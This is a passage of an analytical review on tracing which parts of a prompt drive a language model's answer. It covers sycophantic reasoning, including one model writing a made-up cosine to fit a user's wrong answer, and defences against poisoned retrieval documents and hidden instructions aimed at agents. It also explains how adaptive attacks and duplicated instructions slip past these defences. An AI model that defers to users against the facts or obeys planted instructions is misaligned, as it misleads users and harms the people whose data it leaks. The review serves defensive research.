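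Leave-one-out tests can also misrepresent how profiles and conversation histories interact. A long conversation with the same invented user, without the profile, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 1.7 points. The profile and conversation together raised it by 3.5 points, half as much as the profile alone. Deleting the conversation from the full prompt would therefore raise the rate by about 3.4 points, making it appear that the conversation reduces inappropriate agreement, even though it increased it on its own. One explanation is that the conversation put 32,000 tokens between the profile and the message, which weakened the profile's influence. A keep-only test of each source would avoid this mistake.

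### One decisive sentence or many small nudges

If opinion removal shows that a suggestion changed the answer, resampling can help locate where in the reasoning this happened. Two studies that used resampling reached different conclusions.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each five-turn conversation, a user talked about their worries or personal circumstances, then asked a school science question and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko sampled 20 continuations before and after each sentence of the model's reasoning. A sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor if the share of correct answers falls by at least 50 percentage points after it, and as a correct reasoning anchor if the share rises by at least 50 points.

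In one conversation, the user mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggested that tidal waves and sedimentation are the most common geological events at the edges of tectonic plates. The model first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but in its fifth sentence it cited the destroyed village and switched to the user's answer.

In Duszenko's detailed case study of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 87 per cent of the 101 traces in which the model agreed with the wrong suggestion contained an anchor, compared with 13 per cent of 408 traces that ended correctly. Duszenko concludes that sycophantic reasoning depends on individual sentences that are necessary for the wrong answer, while correct reasoning is spread over many steps.

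Macar and colleagues tested whether reasoning written under the influence of a hint still has an effect when the hint is removed. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B exam questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong option. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of each trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

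As Macar and colleagues copied more of the trace with the hint removed, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually. Each sentence added a little bias that the model didn't immediately correct. The model also wrote "Wait", a common sign that it is about to reconsider, 30 per cent less often when it had seen a hint. They call this "nudged reasoning". Because of it, a tester who deletes an opinion but keeps the reasoning can get the same biased answer and wrongly conclude that the opinion didn't matter.

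The choice of traces explains part of the disagreement. Macar and colleagues excluded reasoning that mentioned the hint, so their traces couldn't contain a sentence like the one about the destroyed village. In Duszenko's study, the word "user" appeared ten times as often in sycophantic anchors as in correct ones, and 22 per cent of the sycophantic anchors deferred to the user's suggestion. A user's personal story also gives the model more to refer to than a one-line hint about a professor does.

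The prompts also differed during resampling. Duszenko kept the conversation, so the user's suggestion could influence every continuation, both before and after the sentence. Macar and colleagues removed the hint, so it could influence continuations only through the copied reasoning. A sentence that defers to the user might have a large effect when the suggestion is still in the prompt and little effect when it isn't.

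The number of rollouts and the threshold probably matter too, since 20 rollouts give noisier estimates than 100. With 20 rollouts and evenly balanced answers, a sentence with no effect would appear to change the rate by 10 points or more about 64 per cent of the time. Duszenko also tried a 10-point threshold, at which 45 per cent of sentences counted as anchors, so many of those could be noise. At a 50-point threshold, about one in 900 sentences with no effect should show a large enough drop to count.

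Macar and colleagues set no threshold and summarised the 40 traces with medians. If each trace had one sudden jump at a different place, the median could still rise gradually. They also plotted ten traces separately and reported that most of those rises were gradual too. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule out an occasional large jump. Running both methods on the same traces, with 100 rollouts per sentence, would give a clearer answer.

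### Checking the anchor counts

The gap between Duszenko's 87 and 13 per cent has a simpler explanation than sycophancy. The changes over a trace, like the advantages that Du and colleagues measured, add up to the difference between its first and last shares of correct answers. About 80 per cent of the traces ended correctly. If a typical trace starts with an 80 per cent chance of a correct answer, one that ends wrongly has to fall by about 80 points, while one that ends correctly has to rise by only 20. So we would expect more large drops in the wrong traces whatever caused the mistakes. A fairer comparison would use mistakes the model made without a suggestion from the user.

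Some of the 101 traces may be ordinary mistakes. Duszenko kept questions that the model answered correctly in more than half of ten attempts without the conversation, so a question it got wrong four times out of ten could still qualify. Repeating the conversation without the final suggestion would have been a better check and also separated the effect of the suggestion from that of the user's story.

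The number of anchors is even harder to explain. Duszenko reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors and 360 correct ones from the 509 traces. If all the sycophantic anchors were in the roughly 88 sycophantic traces that contained one, each of those traces would have almost 17 on average. The drops at those anchors would add up to at least 8.3 in an average trace, but the net fall can't exceed 1, so the trace would also need rises of at least 7.3. The model would have to recover repeatedly, and few of the supposed commitments would be final. Spreading the anchors over all 509 traces would reduce the problem, but it wouldn't fit the finding that only 13 per cent of correct traces contained an anchor.

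Sampling noise doesn't explain the count either. Neighbouring sentences share a set of rollouts, so an estimate that is too low by chance produces a false drop followed by a false rise. Noise should therefore create about as many large rises as large drops, but Duszenko reports four times as many drops.

The program may have compared each sentence with the start of the trace instead of the sentence before it. Every sentence after the first large drop could then count as an anchor. This would explain why the examples include "Maybe I should double-check the solubility of sugar and salt", which seems unlikely to halve a model's chance of answering correctly. But it would probably put many anchors late in the traces, whereas Duszenko found them most often 5 to 15 per cent of the way through. The claim that most sycophantic traces contain at least one large drop is more plausible than the total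 number of anchors, since it requires only one drop per trace.

### When the bias appears

Duszenko also trained probes on the models' activations, and these distinguished sycophantic anchors from correct ones with a balanced accuracy of 74 to 85 per cent. For the Llama-based model, a probe did much better than a classifier that saw only the text, but for Falcon-H1R-7B the text classifier did better. So for some models, the wording is at least as informative as the activations the probe used.

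At the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, probe accuracy was 55 to 68 per cent. Duszenko calls this near chance and concludes that the prompt doesn't determine sycophancy. That is questionable for the smallest model, whose probe scored 68 per cent at the end of the prompt and 77 per cent at the anchor. About two-thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing was therefore present before the reasoning began. If the probes' task was to distinguish anchors from other sentences, the result is even weaker evidence for Duszenko's conclusion, because all the sentences in a trace share the same prompt. A better test would predict from the prompt whether the final answer will match the user's suggestion.

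Other research has found earlier signs of bias. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) report that probes can predict whether a model will rationalise a hinted answer before it writes any reasoning. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) presents probe evidence that instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before they start reasoning. These findings are compatible with gradual nudging, since a model can lean towards an answer from the start and become more committed as it writes.

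### Following the opinion inside the model

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry a user's opinion. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on science questions that each model answered correctly without a user's opinion but wrongly after a user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)". They patched activations at the last token from the run without the opinion into the run with it, which removes part of the opinion's influence.

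In cases selected because Llama-3.1-8B had answered sycophantically, copying the output of just four attention heads reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100 to 13.5 per cent. The opinion began to affect the last token around layer 12, but the answer wasn't readable until layer 17. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

A head that helps choose any answer would also affect sycophantic ones. To rule this out, the researchers swapped the letters of two options without giving an opinion, moving the correct answer from D to B, for example. The early heads had little effect on this change, which suggests they carry the opinion specifically. Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same when the model wrote a free-form answer, when the user gave the opinion after the model's first answer, and when the user described the wrong answer without using its words.

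Only four of the ten heads were the same when the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing another answer. Several of the other heads seemed to suppress the model's original answer, so a tester who patched only the heads that carry the user's opinion could miss this kind of sycophancy. The tester also has no opinion to reverse, but can still compare the model's answers before and after the question.

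Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the effect. The ten strongest opinion-carrying heads in the tuned Llama model had more than twice the influence they had before tuning, while the heads that retrieve answers hardly changed. But the models had to answer immediately, so these results don't show whether an opinion affects written reasoning through one decisive sentence or many small effects.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a clearer example of an opinion shaping written reasoning. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and added that the user had got 4 by hand. The model couldn't calculate the cosine directly. An attribution graph showed that it divided the suggested 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. It then multiplied 0.8 by 5 and confirmed the user's answer.

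Someone reading this reasoning would see that the answer 4 depends on the step that gives 0.8, and changing 0.8 in the text might well change the answer. But the model had chosen 0.8 to fit the user's suggestion. The researchers confirmed this by suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5. Each suppression moved the model away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model wrote reasoning that led to the new one. A tester without access to the activations could find this dependence on the user's suggestion by changing the suggested number and having the model write its reasoning again.

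## Whether dependency tests catch planted text

An attacker can influence a model with text that the user never sees. The attacker may put a false document in a collection that a search program draws on, or hide an instruction in a message or web page that an agent reads. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by sending email or making payments. Planted text that changes an answer or an action is load-bearing, at least jointly with any copies of it, so dependency tests should find it, and in published experiments they often do. But honest text can be load-bearing too, so a high score alone doesn't show that anyone planted the text.

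### Tracing a wrong answer to false documents

Suppose someone adds five leaflets to the chatbot's document collection, each claiming that the new blood-pressure drug is safe with grapefruit juice. The chatbot repeats the claim, and a pharmacist reports the answer as wrong. The operator has to find the five leaflets among possibly millions of documents.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, designed a method called RAGOrigin for this situation. It needs the question and the wrong answer, but not the correct one:

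1. It ranks the documents by similarity to the question and takes them five at a time. The model answers the question from each group alone. The search stops once half of the groups have failed to reproduce the wrong answer.
2. It gives each document in those groups three scores: its similarity to the question, how well it predicts the question's wording, and how likely the wrong answer is when the prompt contains only that document. It then puts the three on a common scale and averages them.
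3. It splits the documents into two clusters by average score and flags the higher one.

If the first group consists of the five leaflets and the second contains no planted text, the search stops after ten documents. The third score is a keep-only test, and each leaflet is enough on its own to produce the wrong answer, so the leaflets can't mask one another's effects.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on nine kinds of attack and five sets of questions, with five planted texts per question. It missed at most 1 per cent of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3 per cent of the other texts it examined. Deleting the flagged texts reduced the share of questions on which the attacks succeeded from 69–100 per cent to 1 per cent or less.

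In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed finding planted text as one use of ContextCite. Zhang and colleagues tested it on one of their datasets, where it classified 64 to 76 per cent of texts correctly, depending on the attack. AttriBoT, the faster version of leave-one-out, scored 53 to 69 per cent. On the same dataset, a filter that caught none of the planted texts scored 50 to 64 per cent, because so many of the texts were not planted. The five planted texts repeat one another, which probably explains much of the poor performance.

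A weakness of RAGOrigin's clustering is that it always puts some texts in the higher group. A version that examined only the five retrieved texts missed up to 80 per cent of the planted ones, probably because it had to divide the texts into two groups even when all five were planted. For the same reason, RAGOrigin would flag some texts after an ordinary mistake by the model. The low false-alarm rate in the main experiments doesn't cover such mistakes, because every reported answer there resulted from an attack.

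### Finding the planted words

A planted claim may be one sentence in an otherwise useful document, so deleting the whole document would lose the rest. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) therefore introduces RAGCharacter, which looks for the responsible words. The operator keeps a log of every prompt. When someone flags an answer, the program masks passages in the logged prompt one at a time and reruns the model. It then does the same with the sentences of the most influential passage, then with phrases, and finally shortens the best phrase by repeated halving.

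In one example, a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. One retrieved passage correctly names Canberra, another says Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a third says "Australia's capital is Sydney." Masking the third passage weakens the wrong answer the most, and the search then narrows to that sentence.

The third passage has a second sentence that gives Sydney as the correct answer, so the model could still give that wrong answer after the first sentence is masked. RAGCharacter can deal with this by keeping each mask and searching again, for up to three rounds. But each round masks text in only one passage, so three rounds could leave two of the five leaflets intact.

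Cui and Liu compared the characters the program marked with those the attacker had planted. Averaged over six models, the F1 ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on one dataset and from 0.69 to 0.96 on the other, depending on the attack. However, the scores are for a span separate from the text the program found by masking. The program picks out this span mainly by searching the suspect passage for the words of the wrong answer. A good score therefore partly reflects the text search, and is weaker evidence that the masking found what caused the answer.

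The number of planted answers to trace also depends on the model. Under these attacks, GPT-5 mini declined to answer 88 to 97 per cent of the time and gave a planted answer 3 to 10 per cent of the time. Several small open models gave a planted answer in most cases on the first dataset.

### Screening documents before the model answers

RAGOrigin and RAGCharacter run only after someone flags an answer. ContextCite can score any answer, right or wrong, but only after the model has written it. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method that runs before the model answers. TRACE needs access to the model's gradients, so an operator can't use it on a model available only through a company's interface.

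TRACE looks for influential words that recur. For each of five retrieved documents, it calculates how strongly each token affects the probability that the model would write "Yes, the answer is:". It keeps the top five tokens, joins neighbouring ones into phrases, and looks for phrases that recur across documents. A second round measures which tokens most affect the probability of each recurring phrase. If the same tokens again appear in several documents, TRACE raises an alarm.

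At a balanced setting, which requires a phrase to recur in four documents and a token in three, TRACE flagged 88 per cent of poisoned document sets and 13 per cent of clean ones. Requiring the token to recur in four documents as well lowered the false-alarm rate to about 8 per cent. The tests covered one family of attack, with five planted documents per question. A single planted document couldn't trigger the alarm at these settings, although it might still change an answer.

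Repetition makes single deletions less useful, but TRACE depends on it. Honest documents also repeat one another, especially when they are right. In about 40 per cent of the false alarms at the balanced setting, the phrase TRACE identified was the correct answer. On 17 questions chosen because at least three honest documents supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39 per cent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE can't distinguish benign agreement from malicious agreement.

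### When a passage outweighs the user's request

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that an agent's actions normally depend most on the user's request. When a hidden instruction succeeds, the action depends more on an outside passage. CausalArmor checks for this reversal whenever the agent proposes a consequential action, such as sending a message or transferring money.

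It calculates a leave-one-out score for the user's request and for each outside passage. The score of an item X is

Δ(X) = [log p(action | everything) − log p(action | everything except X)] / number of tokens in the action.

If U is the request and S is a passage, CausalArmor flags S when

Δ(S) > Δ(U) − τ.

The margin τ is zero by default, and a higher value flags more passages.

Suppose the patient asks an agent to read a message from the pharmacy and email them the collection time. The message contains a hidden instruction, and the agent proposes to send the patient's prescription history to a stranger. This 20-token action has a log probability of −4 with the full prompt, −6 without the patient's request and −44 without the message. The request scores 2/20 = 0.1 and the message scores 40/20 = 2.0, so CausalArmor flags the message.

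For an email that gives the patient the collection time, the three log probabilities might be −5, −35 and −15. The request then scores 1.5 and the message 0.5, so the agent may go ahead. Setting τ to 1.2 would lower the threshold to 0.3, and CausalArmor would flag the same harmless message.

Many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, so Kim and colleagues calculated the scores with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B. When CausalArmor flags a passage, another model rewrites it without the instructions, and the agent tries again. CausalArmor also removes any reasoning the agent wrote after reading the passage, because an agent that has already written that it must make a payment may still make it after the instruction is gone. Attacks succeeded 1.75 per cent of the time on average without this step and 0.29 per cent with it.

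The main experiments used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks. The ranges in the table cover three styles of hidden instruction.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Attacks that succeed, CausalArmor | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, CausalArmor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7–32% | 0.4–0.6% | 54% | 56% |
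| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2–19% | 0–0.5% | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5–9% | 0–0.1% | 93% | 87% |

These figures describe the whole system, including the rewriting and the agent's own resistance to attack. Kim and colleagues don't report how often the dependency test itself caught an attack or flagged a harmless action. The closest evidence on false alarms is that task completion fell by 6 to 7 percentage points for the two stronger models. PromptArmor, a defence that cleans the outside text without first testing for dependence, kept successful attacks equally rare, at 0 to 0.6 per cent, but reduced task completion to 74 per cent for Claude and 77 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The dependency test's main benefit therefore seems to be that it leaves most harmless text alone.

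In a harder test, the attacker was a language model that could read the conversation and rewrite entries in a shop's database. CausalArmor cut the attacker's success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 89 to 4 per cent, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 74 to 71 per cent. The attacker adapted its text to the conversation but not to CausalArmor's scores, and one that adapted to the scores would be harder to defend against.

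Kim and colleagues also prove that the probability of a harmful action during a task is at most

T × M × e^−(β + γ),

where T is the number of steps and M is the number of possible harmful actions. The first margin, β, is how strongly the agent prefers the right action when the outside text is gone, and γ is how much further the cleaned text favours it. With ten steps, five harmful actions and a combined margin of 8, the limit is 1.7 per cent. But the proof assumes that both margins are positive, which means assuming that the cleaning worked. It doesn't show that the leave-one-out test will find the passages that need cleaning.

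### Whether the agent would still make the call

CausalArmor can mistake text that supplies information for a planted instruction. Suppose the patient asks the agent to pay a pharmacy invoice, and the 20-token payment includes an eight-digit account number with one token per digit. Without the invoice, the model would have to guess the digits. This alone lowers the log probability by 8 × ln 10, or about 18, which divided by 20 tokens gives the invoice a score of 0.92. CausalArmor will flag this legitimate invoice unless deleting the patient's request has an even larger effect.

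*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rewriting the outside text instead of deleting it. It tests whether the agent would still make the same tool call if the text kept its facts but no longer read as instructions. A language model turns code-like structures into prose and commands into descriptions, so "email this file" would become "the text says someone should email this file." A stronger setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary. The account number on the invoice should remain after these changes.

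The agent then runs again on the rewritten text, with its earlier actions unchanged. AttriGuard allows the original call if the second run makes the same one. If only the details differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. If the second run doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. Keeping the earlier actions fixed prevents harmless differences from building up between the two runs. But it may also preserve the agent's earlier reasoning that was influenced by the hidden instruction. CausalArmor would remove that reasoning.

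He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with four models on AgentDojo, and none of the four standard attacks succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 67 per cent of harmless tasks with AttriGuard and 58 per cent without it, while Llama 3.3 70B completed 54 per cent with it and 60 per cent without. There were only 92 of these tasks, so differences of a few points could be chance. The rewriting has to be fairly thorough, because when it only turned code-like structures into prose, one kind of attack succeeded 12 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 mini.

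The standard attacks weren't designed to get past AttriGuard, so the researchers also built an automated attacker that used knowledge of how the defence worked and had up to 200 tries per case. It succeeded in 6.6 per cent of 61 cases against Gemini and 9.8 per cent against Llama. PromptArmor, which had stopped every standard attack on the same Gemini cases, let through 30 per cent of the adapted ones. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. An agent looking for information might reasonably do that anyway, so the attacks needed only a mild hint, which contained no command for the rewriting to remove.

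CausalArmor and AttriGuard were both tested against an attack disguised as a note from the user. It succeeded about a third of the time against undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.6 per cent of the time with CausalArmor and never with AttriGuard. The difference between the two defences is too small to rank them, especially as He and colleagues had excluded some cases. CausalArmor roughly doubled the running time under this attack, while AttriGuard nearly tripled it under a similar one.

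### Copies that hide one another

Suppose two messages in the patient's inbox contain the same hidden instruction. The harmful email has a log probability of −4 with both messages, −4.2 with only one and −44 with neither. Each message scores 0.01. If the patient's request scores 0.1, CausalArmor flags nothing, even though the two messages together score 2.0.

Kim and colleagues argue that an attack spread over several passages still needs one decisive instruction, which will stand out. This is plausible if the instruction is divided into parts, because the action may need every part, so each would score highly. The argument doesn't apply to copies of an instruction, because the agent needs only one. Kim and colleagues suggest testing groups of passages in future work.

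One extra run without any of the outside text would reveal the two messages in this example. But it would also remove every legitimate fact the agent needs, so many harmless actions would look suspicious. Deleting passages with similar content together would be more selective. AttriGuard is less exposed to the problem because it rewrites all the outside text at once.

### Dependence and deceit

Suppose the drug's genuine label is the only document that warns against grapefruit juice. Deleting it could have the same effect as deleting a planted false warning about a harmless drug. The scores would then be the same because the model depends on both texts in the same way. Substitution and resampling can't distinguish the two texts either, since they also measure dependence.

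An investigator can use a high score to decide which text to check first, then find out who published it, when it entered the collection and whether independent sources agree. RAGOrigin reports so few false alarms partly because someone has already done some of this checking and established that the answer is wrong. Even then, the text that produced the answer may be an out-of-date label or an honest mistake.

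With agents, the important question is whether the user authorised the action. If the patient says "do everything on the list in this file", the file is supposed to control the agent's actions, so a legitimate list may outweigh the request in CausalArmor's test. AttriGuard has the opposite problem, because an item that an attacker added to the list may survive the rewriting as part of what the patient asked for. He and colleagues treat such requests as outside the scope of their defence. They removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases because either the user had handed over control in this way or the attack didn't involve a tool.

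### False alarms when attacks are rare

Planted text is rare in ordinary use, but every case in the attack experiments contains it. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, 1 per cent of which result from a hidden instruction, and a test catches 95 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other calls.

| | Calls | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injected | 100 | 95 | 5 |
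| Harmless | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 alerts, or 16 per cent, are real. With TRACE's detection rate of 88 per cent and false-alarm rate of 13 per cent, and one poisoned set of documents in every hundred, about 6 per cent of alerts would be real.

A second test with the same rates would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. About 90 injected calls and 25 harmless ones would then fail both tests. But two dependency tests are likely to make many of the same mistakes, such as flagging the honest invoice. A check on where the text came from would be more likely to catch different errors.

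False alarms also add up over a long task. If each harmless call has a 5 per cent chance of triggering one, a task with 18 calls has a 60 per cent chance of at least one. AttriGuard's worst result on harmless tasks was a drop of about 20 per cent for Llama on travel bookings, which take up to 18 calls, and He and colleagues give a similar explanation for it.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after the alert. CausalArmor cleans the passage and lets the agent try again, so a false alarm may cause only a short delay. AttriGuard blocks the call, which can stop the task. He et al. suggest asking the user to confirm flagged calls. With the numbers in the table, five out of six of those requests would be unnecessary, and users might start approving them without reading them.
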